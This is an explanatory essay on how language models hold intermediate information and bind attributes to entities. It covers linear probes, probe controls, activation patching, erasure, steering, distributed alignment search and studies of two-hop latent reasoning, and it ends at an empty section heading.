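# Where Language Models Store Intermediate Information, and Why They Fail to Bind It to the Right Entity

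## What are intermediate states, linear probes and the binding problem?

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. It calculates these probabilities through many steps of arithmetic, and most of what it computes never appears in the output. For example, given the text "The apple is in Box A, the pear is in Box B. Box B contains the", a competent model continues with "pear". To do this reliably for either box and any pair of fruits, it has to hold something equivalent to "the pear is in Box B" at some point in the computation, though it never writes those words. An intermediate state is information of this sort, which a model computes while processing a text and holds in its internal numbers (its activations).

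Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks want to know where a model stores intermediate states and in what form. One of their main tools is the linear probe, a small classifier trained to predict a chosen piece of information from the model's activations. They are often interested in errors, because a model can hold every piece of information it needs (apple, pear, Box A, Box B) and still wrongly put the apple in Box B. The binding problem, which long predates language models, is the question of how a system keeps track of which pieces belong together.

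### From tokens to an answer

The models discussed here are transformers, a type of network that dates from 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which can be whole words or smaller word pieces, according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). For the box text, we can treat each word as one token. Every token starts out as a vector, a list of numbers that the model looks up in a table. Within a model, all these vectors have the same length, which ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

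The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out what one layer does to the vector x at a single token position. Leaving aside a rescaling step, it makes two additions:

x′ = x + attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x″ = x′ + feedforward(x′)

The attention block brings in information from other positions, while the feedforward block works on one position alone. Each block adds its output to the vector already at that position, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all previous layers. A layer's output stays in the sum unless a later layer removes it, so the vector at layer 20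 may still contain something that layer 3 added.

Information moves between positions only through attention. Each attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel. At position i, a head assigns a weight a_ij to every position j up to and including i. The weights add up to 1, and the head's output is the sum over j of a_ij · x_j · M, where M is a learned matrix that determines what the head copies. Other learned matrices determine the weights, and therefore which positions the head copies from.

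Attention at position i can use only positions up to i. When the model processes "apple", the words "Box A" come later in the text, so the vector at "apple" cannot contain the apple's location at any layer. The earliest position that can hold the location is the "A". Similarly, no vector in the first sentence can depend on which box the text later asks about. The requested fruit must be available at the last "the", which is the query position, meaning the last token before the answer.

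To produce the answer, the model multiplies the final vector at the query position by one more matrix, which yields a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If "pear" had a logit of 6 and "apple" a logit of 4, and no other token came close, "pear" would get a probability of about 0.88. Only the vector at the query position enters this last step, so information at other positions can affect the answer only if an attention head has carried it over.

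### What a linear probe measures

A residual stream vector is a few thousand numbers without captions. To find out whether it contains, say, the contents of Box B, a researcher writes several thousand texts like the one above with varying fruits and boxes, and so knows the right label for each. The next step is to run the model on all of them and save the vector h at one chosen position and layer. The researcher then trains a classifier of the form

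p = softmax(Wh + b)

in which p is a list of probabilities, one per fruit. W has one row of weights for each fruit, and b has one number for each. With ten fruits and vectors of length 4,096 that makes 40,970 numbers to learn. Training adjusts W and b and nothing else; the language model stays frozen. If the classifier then does better than a stated baseline on texts it has not met before, the information is *decodable* from that position and layer.

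This formula comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which compares its probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, because they take readings without changing what they measure. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the general idea slightly further back, to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties.

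There are two reasons to use a linear classifier. First, a probe that can do a lot of computation might work out the answer itself from simpler information in the vector, so its success would be weak evidence that the model had worked it out. A weighted sum can do much less of this. Second, each transformer block starts by applying a linear map to the residual stream, apart from the rescaling, and the step from the final vector to the logits is also linear. Information that a linear probe can pick up is therefore in a form that later parts of the model could use directly, though the probe's success doesn't show that they do.

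Training a probe at every layer shows how the probes' error changes with depth. Alain and Bengio did this for ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, and trained each probe to predict the category. The probe on the raw pixels got 99% of test images wrong. The error was 94% after the first of the network's sixteen blocks, 77% after the eighth, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the last, and it rarely rose from one block to the next.

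All the information about the category was already in the pixels, but the probe could use almost none of it there. The layers rearranged it into a form that a weighted sum can use. They could not have added information about the input. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which states that if Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. A depth curve therefore tracks how accessible a piece of information is, not whether it is present.

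*LPASS* (2025), a paper on finding security flaws in code, describes the usual practice for language models as one probe after each layer. The resulting curve needs more careful reading than ResNet-50's because researchers normally probe one token position at a time. At the query position of the box text, the vector before the first layer is just the vector for "the". That vector is the same whatever the boxes contain, so a probe there can do no better than guessing. If accuracy climbs at layer 15, attention may have copied information about the fruit from an earlier position at that depth, or the information may have been there for some layers in a form the probe could not use. ResNet-50's probes predicted what the network was trained to predict, so there was reason to expect their accuracy to rise with depth. There is no such reason for an intermediate state, which can appear at one layer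 and fade at a later one.

### The binding problem

A system that records only which features are present will list red, blue, square and circle when shown a red square next to a blue circle. It will produce the same list for a blue square next to a red circle. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines this problem precisely using two codes. The feature code has an entry for every possible feature, and the object code has an entry for every possible combination of features. Each entry is 1 if the feature or combination is present and 0 if it is absent.

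| Scene | Feature code (red, blue, square, circle) | Object code (red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle) |
|---|---|---|
| Red square, blue circle | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Blue square, red circle | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |

The object code determines the feature code, but not the reverse. Huang and colleagues define the binding information in a representation Z as I(O;Z) − I(F;Z), the information Z carries about the object code O minus the information it carries about the feature code F. The subtraction removes what the features already explain. If the two scenes in the table are equally likely, the feature code is the same every time and carries no information, while the object code carries one bit. A representation that only lists features captures none of that bit.

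The same problem arises in text when a network combines words by adding their vectors. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that the vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs" have the same sum in any order, so "dogs chase cats" would get the same code as "cats chase dogs". They investigate the tensor product as a remedy, which multiplies the vector for a word by a vector for its role. A transformer avoids the problem at first because each token has its own vector. But the problem returns at the query position, where a single vector has to represent what Box B contains, not just that an apple and a pear are present.

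Something similar happens in image models. Huang and colleagues trained probes on Vision Transformers, which treat patches of a picture as tokens. The full set of patch vectors held the binding information almost perfectly, but the single vector meant to summarise the image held less than half of it.

The binding problem has roots in the psychology of perception. Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, proposed that people must direct attention to objects one at a time whenever telling them apart depends on a combination of features, such as colour and shape. (This is attention in the everyday sense, not the transformer's attention block.) Reuther, Chakravarthi and Hunt (2019), in *The eye that binds*, summarise the theory as saying that an object's features are unbound until attention reaches it, and can trade places with those of other objects. Treisman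 and Schmidt reported such swaps in 1982. *Illusory conjunctions and the cerebral hemispheres* describes how people who see a brief flash of blue As and red Bs quite often report a blue B or a red A. They make this mistake more often than they report a colour or letter that was not on display, such as a green A. So people can register the features correctly but pair them wrongly, and a model makes a very similar mistake when it answers "apple" for Box B.

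*On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) credits Rosenblatt with pointing out a simple form of the problem in neural networks in 1961. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn made the best-known argument from this problem against connectionism, the view that the mind works like a network of simple connected units, without structured symbols. Suppose a network represents the belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally by switching on units for John-as-agent, loves, Mary-as-patient, Bill-as-agent, hates and Sally-as-patient. The same units also represent the belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. Although the units mark each person's role, nothing ties Mary to the loving rather than the hating. One could add a unit for each complete combination, such as being the agent of a loving of Mary, but then the number of units approaches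 the number of sentences in the language.

Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that thought needs representations with parts and structure, and that a network with such representations would merely implement a symbolic system. Chater and Oaksford (1990) replied in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* that connectionists had been trying to build structured representations into networks for years, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement. That reply seems right, and it makes much of the dispute an empirical question of whether a given network has a way of binding and how reliably it works.

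Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, study that question in language models. In their example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. A model may have learned in training that Paris is the capital of France and stored that fact in its weights. But it learns that Alice lives there only from the input text, so the pairing of Alice with Paris has to be in its activations. They propose that models add matching tags, called binding IDs, to the activations of an entity and of its attribute.

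### Three ways to put the apple in Box B

An entity is a person or thing in the text, and an attribute is anything the text says about it. In the running example, the boxes are the entities and their contents are the attributes. If the model continues with "apple", it names an attribute that belongs to another entity, which is called a binding failure. At least three internal errors could produce this output, and the output alone does not show which one occurred.

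The model may never have encoded the attribute. The token "pear" always has its own vector, but the model might not have computed that the pear is the contents of anything. This is easier to imagine when the model must infer the attribute, as in the Alice example, where the text never mentions Paris. If the model does not infer Paris from France, it has no attribute to bind, and a probe for the attribute should do no better than guessing.

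The model may instead have encoded both fruits as contents but attached them to the wrong boxes. A probe that only identifies which fruits are in the boxes would then succeed, but a probe for the contents of Box B would return "apple", matching the model's incorrect answer.

In the remaining case, the model attaches the information to the right entity but does not use it. The probe for Box B outputs "pear", while the model answers "apple". The pairing might be stored at the "B" of the first sentence, with no attention head copying it to the query position. It might also reach the query position, but "apple" still gets the higher logit.

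These expectations are hard to test with linear probes. A linear probe can fail even when the information is present. In Huang and colleagues' image models, for example, most of the binding information in the summary vector was quadratic, so recovering it required multiplying entries of the vector with one another, which a linear probe cannot do. Belinkov's main criticism of probing is that researchers train the probe separately from the model, so even an accurate probe does not show whether the model uses the information the probe found. A probe can therefore provide evidence that a model had the right binding, but showing that the model did not use it requires other evidence.

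The choice of texts also matters. A probe that is right on 95% of all texts may be wrong on exactly the 5% where the model is wrong, so its average accuracy is little help in understanding the failures. A model can also answer correctly without binding anything. In the box text, the pear is the last fruit mentioned, so a model that repeated the last fruit would be right about Box B. Asking about Box A would reveal the problem, because the model would wrongly answer "pear" again.

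## How can one tell whether a model uses what a probe finds?

A probe that scores above chance at the query position may be reading a binding, but its score may also have a simpler explanation. Controls can rule out most of these simpler explanations. To find out whether the model uses the binding, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's answer changes.

### What a probe can pick up without any binding

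The fair baseline for a probe that names an entity's attribute is the present-set baseline, which is 1/K for K attributes in the prompt. For example, suppose a text puts eight fruits, drawn from a pool of 25, in eight boxes, and a probe is trained to name the fruit in the requested box. Guessing from the whole pool is right 1/25 = 4% of the time. But if the vector at the query position encodes only which fruits are in the text, and not where each one is, the probe can guess among those eight and be right 1/8 = 12.5% of the time. That is about three times the accuracy of guessing from the whole pool, even though the vector doesn't bind any fruit to its box.

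A probe, like a model, can use the last-fruit shortcut, which gives the right answer half the time if half the texts ask about the last box. The probe can also learn a pattern of its own, because with 25 fruits it has about 100,000 adjustable numbers, enough to memorise a good deal about a few thousand texts. For example, if the apple happens to be in Box A in most of the training texts, the probe can learn to answer "apple" whenever the vector identifies Box A as the requested box.

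Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this last problem. Their real task was to predict, for example, a word's part of speech. For the control task they gave each distinct word a random label, which it kept wherever it appeared. They reasoned that only the probe itself could learn such labels, and defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

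On parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the reasoning behind selectivity, because its own probe scored 74% on a control task of this kind even though other experiments suggested that the probe was learning little by itself. A vector usually identifies its word, and the control task gives each word a fixed label, so some of the accuracy comes from the representation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead proposes measuring how briefly one can encode the labels given the vectors. The encoding is longer when the probe has to memorise, so the measure takes the probe's complexity into account.

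Selectivity alone does not show that a representation encodes binding, though *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the property being probed. If each text gets a random control label from the pool of 25, a probe that detects only which fruits are present scores 12.5% on the real task and 4% on the control, so its selectivity is positive even though it detects no binding. The control has to match the shortcut it is meant to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control that matches position. Its probes predict whether a vector saved during a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when transplanted into another run, and vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often. The control therefore shuffles the true labels only among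 vectors from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperform it.

A researcher also needs separate texts for fitting the probe, choosing the layer and reporting the result. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) describes a probe on Llama-2-7B whose error was 0.05 on its training data and 0.38 on new data. Choosing the best layer on the test texts also makes the result look better than it is, though by less. With 200 test texts and a true accuracy of 12.5% at each of 32 layers, the best layer would reach about 17% by luck if the layers' errors were independent.

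The most useful control for binding changes only the queried entity. Eight prompts share the same eight declarations, but each asks about a different box, so the correct label changes while the fruits and their order stay the same. A probe that reads only which fruits are present, or which came last, gives the same answer to all eight questions and is right once. All eight prompts should go in the same data split, and fruits should be paired with boxes at random across sets, or the probe can still learn that Box A means apple. The control works equally well when the model answers the questions wrongly.

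### How much of the vector does the information explain?

Probe accuracies for different kinds of information are hard to compare. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) probed a speech model and could identify the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but this doesn't mean that the speaker matters more to the representation. Their encoding probe instead predicts the activations from the features. They fit a regression on all the features, then drop one set, refit, and record how much the unexplained variance (1 − R²) rises. The rise is what that set contributes beyond the others.

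The two kinds of probe can give very different results. In a version of the speech model fine-tuned to recognise speakers, an ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds from the top layers better than a baseline, but dropping the phonetic features from the regression barely raised the unexplained variance, while dropping speaker identity raised it almost to 1. In BERT, an older text model, Shen and colleagues found that grammatical features explained some of the variance even when the regression included word meanings, so probes for grammar there are not just detecting word identity. For the box text, one could predict the vectors from the list of fruits present and the fruit in the requested box, then drop the latter and measure how much the unexplained variance rises.

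This method is still correlational, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge. The size of a feature set also affects its apparent contribution, and a model could rely heavily on something that accounts for very little of the variance.

### Patching and erasure

Activation patching intervenes in the model's computation, while probes, encoding probes and methods that turn intermediate vectors straight into logits leave it unchanged. Suppose one text has the apple in Box A and the pear in Box B, a second has them swapped, and both ask what is in Box B. The researcher runs the model on the second text and saves the vector at one position and layer. They then run the model on the first text, replace the vector at the same position and layer with the saved one, and let the remaining layers finish. If the answer changes from "pear" to "apple", the saved vector held enough of the difference between the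 texts to determine the answer.

Patching a whole vector does not reveal which part of it mattered. It can also succeed trivially, as it always does at the query position after the last layer, because the model computes its answer directly from that vector. A failed patch is not conclusive either, because other positions may hold the same information. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) notes that some components affect the output only after a researcher disables another one.

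Erasure targets what the probe found. If w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, then

h′ = h − (h · w)w

removes everything the vector h has along w. For a probe with several directions, the researcher removes the whole subspace they span. People tend to read a large drop in the model's accuracy as evidence that it needed the information, and no drop as evidence that it didn't.

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, argues that neither conclusion follows. Suppose a vector stores a value y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Erasure leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can still read y perfectly. Whether the model fails now depends on which copy it uses. Jiang tested small models trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string of bits has had an odd number of ones so far. In nearly every run, new probes trained after the erasure were essentially as accurate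 as the original ones.

The remedy is to erase a direction, fit a new probe, and repeat until no linear probe beats chance. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues combined this with a check on the model's behaviour and called it amnesic probing. Jiang adds random subspaces of equal size as a control. On two tasks, erasing a single direction had lowered the models' accuracy by at most 4.9%. Repeated erasure removed between 78% and 98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while erasing random subspaces removed at most 4%. The earlier null results therefore came from erasing only one direction. However, most of the repeated erasures reached a limit of 100 directions before every probe had fallen to chance, and they remove only what a linear probe can read. In one run, a new probe was at chance after 23 directions had been erased, but the model still solved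 the task.

Erasing a single direction sometimes changes a model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) removed the direction of a probe for whether a statement is true, which flipped the model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements. This is good evidence that the direction has an effect, but because of the refitting problem, it doesn't rule out another copy of the information in the model.

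### Steering and learned subspaces

Steering adds a direction instead of removing one: h′ = h + αd, where α sets how much is added. If adding a "pear" direction makes the model answer "pear", that direction can influence the output, but the model may not normally use it. For example, at the last layer, adding the output matrix's row for "pear" raises the logit of "pear" whatever the boxes contain.

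Steering along a direction in the middle of a network can change the output even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. Imagine a vector with two coordinates (a, b). Coordinate a is 1 when Box B holds the pear and −1 when it holds the apple, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read b, which is 0 in every ordinary text. Adding to b therefore steers the model, though b plays no part in its normal answers. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) concludes from successful steering that a direction helps produce the output, but steering alone doesn't support that conclusion.

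Failed steering also needs careful interpretation. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) added the direction of a perfectly accurate truth probe to a model that never answered truthfully in one type of context. At small doses, the model still gave no truthful answers in 1,000 trials per dose. But its rate of truthful answers was already zero, so the test could only have detected an increase, and the largest of these doses was under 9% of the typical length of the vector it was added to.

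Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the subspace from interventions. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes it as training a rotation of the activation vector. Given two texts with vectors h and s, DAS rotates both, replaces k coordinates of h with those of s, rotates the result back and runs the rest of the model. Training adjusts the rotation, but not the model, until the swap changes the answer as swapping the chosen variable should. For example, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses DAS to look for the carry in arithmetic, with pairs of problems whose answers differ in a single digit. It uses 1,024 pairs for training, 256 for tuning and 64 for evaluation. The learned subspaces take up about half of the 4,096 dimensions, so DAS does not necessarily find a small subspace.

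A successful swap is more specific than a successful patch, because it changes one variable and should leave others alone. But it can still work through a pathway that is normally dormant, as Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024. In the two-coordinate example, the pear vector is (1, 0) and the apple vector is (−1, 0). Replacing only the pear vector's component along the diagonal with the apple vector's gives (0, −1). The answer changes because the swap has turned a difference in a, which the model doesn't use, into a value of b that never occurs naturally.

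*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) calculates how much training can inflate an effect in this way. Let m be the average difference between the paired vectors and w the direction later layers respond to. To a first approximation, swapping along a unit direction d changes the output by (d · w)(d · m). Swapping along m or along w gives the same effect, w · m. If the angle between them is θ, swapping along the direction halfway between them gives ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times that effect, or 3.4 times at 80°. The dormant pathway is the limiting case of 90°, where swapping changes the output only along directions that combine m and w.

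*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) also warns that a subspace can satisfy the swap objective simply because the search is flexible. It guards against this by restricting the search to linear subspaces, subtracting what random subspaces achieve, and testing whether the learned subspace works on types of text it was not trained on. The last safeguard seems to me the most convincing as a general standard, because there is no reason to expect a subspace that merely fits the training pairs to transfer.

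### An accurate probe for dates that the model seems to ignore

*When and How Long?* (Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss, 2026) compares a probe with a learned subspace on questions such as how many days lie between March 15th and June 22nd. The probe predicts the day of the year as a point on a circle. The main test was at layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model that gets 42% of the questions right. The probe reached an R² of 0.98 at that layer, but erasing its subspace lowered accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points, about as much as erasing a random subspace. Erasing a four-dimensional subspace found with DAS lowered accuracy from 42% to 0%.

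They then measured the angle between the two subspaces, which they call the readout–mediator angle:

θ̄ = (1/k) Σ arccos σᵢ(U_P U_Mᵀ)

The rows of U_P and U_M are perpendicular unit vectors that span the probe's subspace and the causal subspace, and the singular values σᵢ are the cosines of the angles between the subspaces' best-matched directions. For k = 1, there is only one such angle, the ordinary angle between two lines. The measured angle was 87.9°, but small subspaces of a large space are almost always nearly perpendicular. For random subspaces, the expected angle is about arccos √(k/d), which is 87.6° for k = 4 and vectors of length d = 2,304. The probe's subspace was therefore no closer to the causal one than expected by chance, and Fadnavis and colleagues point out that a perpendicular subspace can still affect the output by another route.

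The pattern held in four models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, where erasing the causal subspace lowered accuracy by 42 to 51 points. It also held for single-digit addition, where erasing the causal subspace lowered accuracy by 68 points and erasing the probe's subspace lowered it by 0. For distances along a number line, erasing the causal subspace lowered accuracy by 20 points, while erasing the probe's subspace raised it by 6. Even in an untrained copy of the model Pythia 1.4B, the date probe had an R² of 0.956, because distinct words have distinct vectors before training and the probe could predict dates almost entirely from those.

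It is less clear how much the main result shows about dates. Fadnavis and colleagues trained the "DAS" subspace to do as much damage as possible when removed, rather than deriving it by swapping activations between texts. This finds where the model is vulnerable, which may not be where it stores dates. After the erasure, the model's answers no longer began with a number, and the features closest to the subspace at layer 1 responded to forms of "to be". But the same erasure left simple arithmetic and counting intact and lowered the score on a subtraction task by 10 points, so it did not break the model generally.

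The null result for the probe is harder to interpret because the probe's subspace held only 3% of the vector's length, compared with 4% for a random subspace and 19% for the causal one. Jiang treats the erasure of a single direction as uninterpretable when that direction holds so little of the vector's length. Fadnavis and colleagues also tried LEACE, a method designed to remove everything a linear probe could read, and accuracy did not fall, which partly answers this objection.

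Probes systematically tend to land on such directions. The least-squares solution points along Σ⁻¹c, where c is the covariance of the activations with the target and Σ is the covariance of the activations. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ favours directions in which the activations hardly vary. A penalty on large weights (ridge regression) counteracts this. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, unpenalised probes decoded best on the data used to fit them, but they had almost no causal effect and were nearly perpendicular to the DAS directions. Probes whose penalty was chosen for its effect under intervention came close to the DAS directions. Fadnavis and colleagues also used ridge regression but did not choose the penalty this way. Part of the gap between what a probe can decode and what the model uses may therefore come from how researchers fit the probe.

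### Brackets, and a model that reads its own geometry after all

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, chose a task where the relevant variables are known exactly. They trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on balanced brackets such as ([{}]). To produce the correct closing bracket, the model needs the type of the most recent bracket still open. Probes could also recover the nesting depth (a correlation of 0.67 with the true value) and, more weakly, the distance between brackets in the nesting structure (0.35).

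Erasing the depth direction had no effect on the harder versions of the task, and neither did erasing a two-dimensional distance subspace in the base model. Blocking the second layer's attention from the closing position to the matching open bracket cut accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, while blocking a random connection cut it by 0.014. Patching gave consistent results. Restoring the closing position's vector before the second layer's attention recovered no answers, and restoring it afterwards recovered all of them. Sharma and colleagues note that the architecture guarantees the second result, so only the first is informative.

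The probes read the output of the final block, after attention has already fetched the bracket. Erasing their directions from the residual stream at that point therefore can't show whether the model uses depth and distance to find the bracket. Sharma and colleagues also removed the probes' directions from the queries and keys, the vectors from which a head computes its attention weights. With eight dimensions removed, attention to the correct bracket fell by 0.778, so the model apparently does use some of this geometry to direct its attention to the bracket.

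## At which layers do intermediate results appear?

Researchers had to show that models store intermediate states before they could ask where. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) probed two early transformers, BART and T5, for the situation a text describes. A linear probe recovered each entity's current properties and relations from the models' internal vectors, and editing those vectors changed what the models wrote next in predictable ways.

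*Emergent World Representations* (2022) studied a small transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, in which a move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses in a line. The model saw only lists of earlier moves, never a board or the rules. Small neural networks trained on its activations could recover the colour of the disc on each square, but linear probes did much worse. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) then found that linear probes work well on the same model if they predict whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, instead of whether it is black or white. Converting one description into the other takes a multiplication. If "mine" and "black to move" each count as +1 and their opposites as −1, a disc is black when the product is +1, and a weighted sum cannot compute that product. A linear probe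 can therefore fail only because the researcher chose the wrong variable to predict.

### The unstated step in a two-hop question

Depth matters more when a model needs one result to work out the next. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", it needs to know that John Lennon performed the song and that Yoko Ono was his wife. Lennon is the bridge entity, which the prompt never names. If the model has to answer without writing out its reasoning, it can represent Lennon only in an intermediate state.

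In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the bridge in six models with about 7 to 70 billion parameters. They left out questions that a model could answer without the song's title or without the word "performer". They read vectors with Patchscopes, which copies a vector into a second prompt that leads the model to describe what the vector represents. If the model described John Lennon, they counted the bridge as decodable.

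The table gives average layers for Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers. All the wrong answers are to questions where the model answered correctly when asked about each fact separately.

| Event | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge first decodable at "Imagine" | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Information first detected moving to the query position | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| Correct answer first decodable at the query position | 13.5 | 17.2 |

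When the model failed, information tended to leave "Imagine" before the bridge was readable there. The bridge can also appear too late to be useful, because each layer has its own weights and runs only once. If only the first ten layers store the fact about Lennon's wife, the model can't retrieve it using a vector that first represents Lennon at layer 12. But the bridge appeared later in failures than in successes in only four of the six models, and slightly earlier in the other two.

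Biran and colleagues tested the explanation by back-patching. They took a vector from a later layer, inserted it at the same position in an earlier layer, and let the model continue, so the vector went through some layers a second time. This could produce the right answer for 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and position. These are best-case figures, because a question counted as solved if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs. The results show that many failures can be corrected using facts the model already has, but they don't show that the failures happened because the intermediate result appeared too late.

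Patchscopes has a related weakness, because the readout may itself help compute the answer. Biran and colleagues inserted each vector at every layer of the second prompt, including layers earlier than its source, so the vector could go through some layers a second time. They decoded the correct answer at the query position in 33% to 65% of failures, but the model may not have found those answers in the original run.

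### Why later layers may not have the fact

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain the missing second step in more detail. They trained eight-layer transformers on invented facts. The models saw every fact on its own, but only some of the facts also appeared in two-hop training questions. After training, the models could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in one of those training questions, even when the first had not. If the second fact had only appeared on its own, accuracy stayed near chance.

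The difficulty lay in the upper layers rather than in the bridge. The bridge was readable at layer 5, and by late in training, replacing its vector with one for the same entity from another fact usually left the answer correct. For single facts, a linear map could predict the final vector from the one at layer 5 almost perfectly, which suggests that the answer was already there and the upper layers only had to pass it on. Training had never required these layers to look up those facts from a bridge. Adding such training improved accuracy substantially, as did sharing weights between the upper and lower halves of the network, which made the facts available early available again later. *Back Attention* (2025) proposes a different change with a similar aim, feeding information from higher layers back to lower ones.

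*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports a related pattern in larger models. Models including Llama 3 8B could not combine two invented facts learned in fine-tuning, but they could combine an invented fact with a natural one. This fits Zhang and colleagues' account if the models had already learned in pretraining to use natural facts as part of a longer chain.

The answer sometimes becomes decodable before the bridge. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four hops. On two-hop questions, the bridge appeared first, as usual. But on four-hop questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer was decodable at the last token from layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge became decodable at the subject only at layer 5.6. GPT-J, an older model, did not show this reversal on average (layer 9.5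 for the answer and 5.4 for the bridge), though it had only 42 such questions. Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many related facts at once and later attention selects among them. An answer decodable at layer 4 is probably closer to a guess from the wording than to the result of four lookups, and Liu and colleagues also compare it to intuition.

Models have become much better at two-hop questions. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, measured 9.7% accuracy for GPT-4 and 60% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini reached 60% when the numbers from 1 to 300 were added after the question, and 46% without them. This filler adds token positions but no layers, because a result computed at layer 12 of a filler token is available to later tokens only from layer 13. Running out of layers therefore can't fully explain the failures. Scale also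 seems to matter. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), two-hop answers began to beat guessing only in the largest training runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens.

*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested the open models DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron on two-hop questions and found that they did much better when the facts were in the prompt than when they had to recall them from their weights. From memory they got 37% to 64% right, although they knew every fact involved. With the facts in the prompt, under invented names, all three got 100%. The timing account predicts this, because attention can fetch a fact from the prompt at many layers. The prompt condition is also more relevant to the box text, whose facts are all in the prompt. But having the facts in the prompt is not always enough. Given a random network of 50 to 60 points as a list of connections,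 the same models could name a point exactly two steps from a given one only 9% to 40% of the time.

### Choosing an option before finding its letter

Answering a multiple-choice question requires binding, because the model has to choose an option and then give its letter. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B to identify the winning option in school science questions. At the line break after the last option, the probes could identify the winning option from the middle layers. At the words that introduce the answer, their accuracy was low until the late layers, where it rose sharply.

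They then shuffled the letters but kept the options in the same order, so the second option might be labelled D. Without retraining, the probe at the line break could still identify the winner's place in the list, but not its letter. The probe near the answer could identify only the letter.

Patching the winner probe's subspace at that line break had almost no effect on the answer, while patching it at the opening bracket just before the letter had a large effect. Despite this result, another experiment by Wong and colleagues suggests that the model does use its early choice. A separate probe predicted, from the line break after each option, whether that option was correct. They edited only this probe's direction, copying values between two versions of a question in which the correct answer had different letters. When they matched options by letter, the edit closed 75% to 87% of the gap in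 the letter's logit in Llama, and 38% to 45% in Qwen. When they matched options by content, it closed at most 5%.

The direction may mark an option as correct, which is a simpler reading than their inference that it is tied to the letter. On this reading, matching by content changes little because the right content already carries the mark, whereas matching by letter moves the mark to another option. The model would then mark options as it reads them and look up the marked option's letter when it has to answer.

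Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, found that a model can also delay mental arithmetic until the last token of the prompt. They studied sums such as 42 + 20 − 15 in Llama-3-8B. In the first 15 layers, they replaced each vector with its average over many sums that had the same token in that position, which removed any information about the other numbers. In the next two layers, they let only the last token attend to the numbers. The remaining layers then had to compute the answer at the last token without further information from other tokens. On additions of three numbers, this reduced network gave the right answer in 99.5% of the cases where the full model did.

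The model therefore doesn't need to add the first two numbers at an earlier position and pass on the total. Mamidanna and colleagues see a conflict with the hop-by-hop account, but their result concerns token positions rather than the order of the calculation, which could still have proceeded step by step through the 15 layers available at the last token. The reduced network also failed almost completely on word problems about people and cookies, which are closer to the box text than bare sums are.

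### The Jacobian lens

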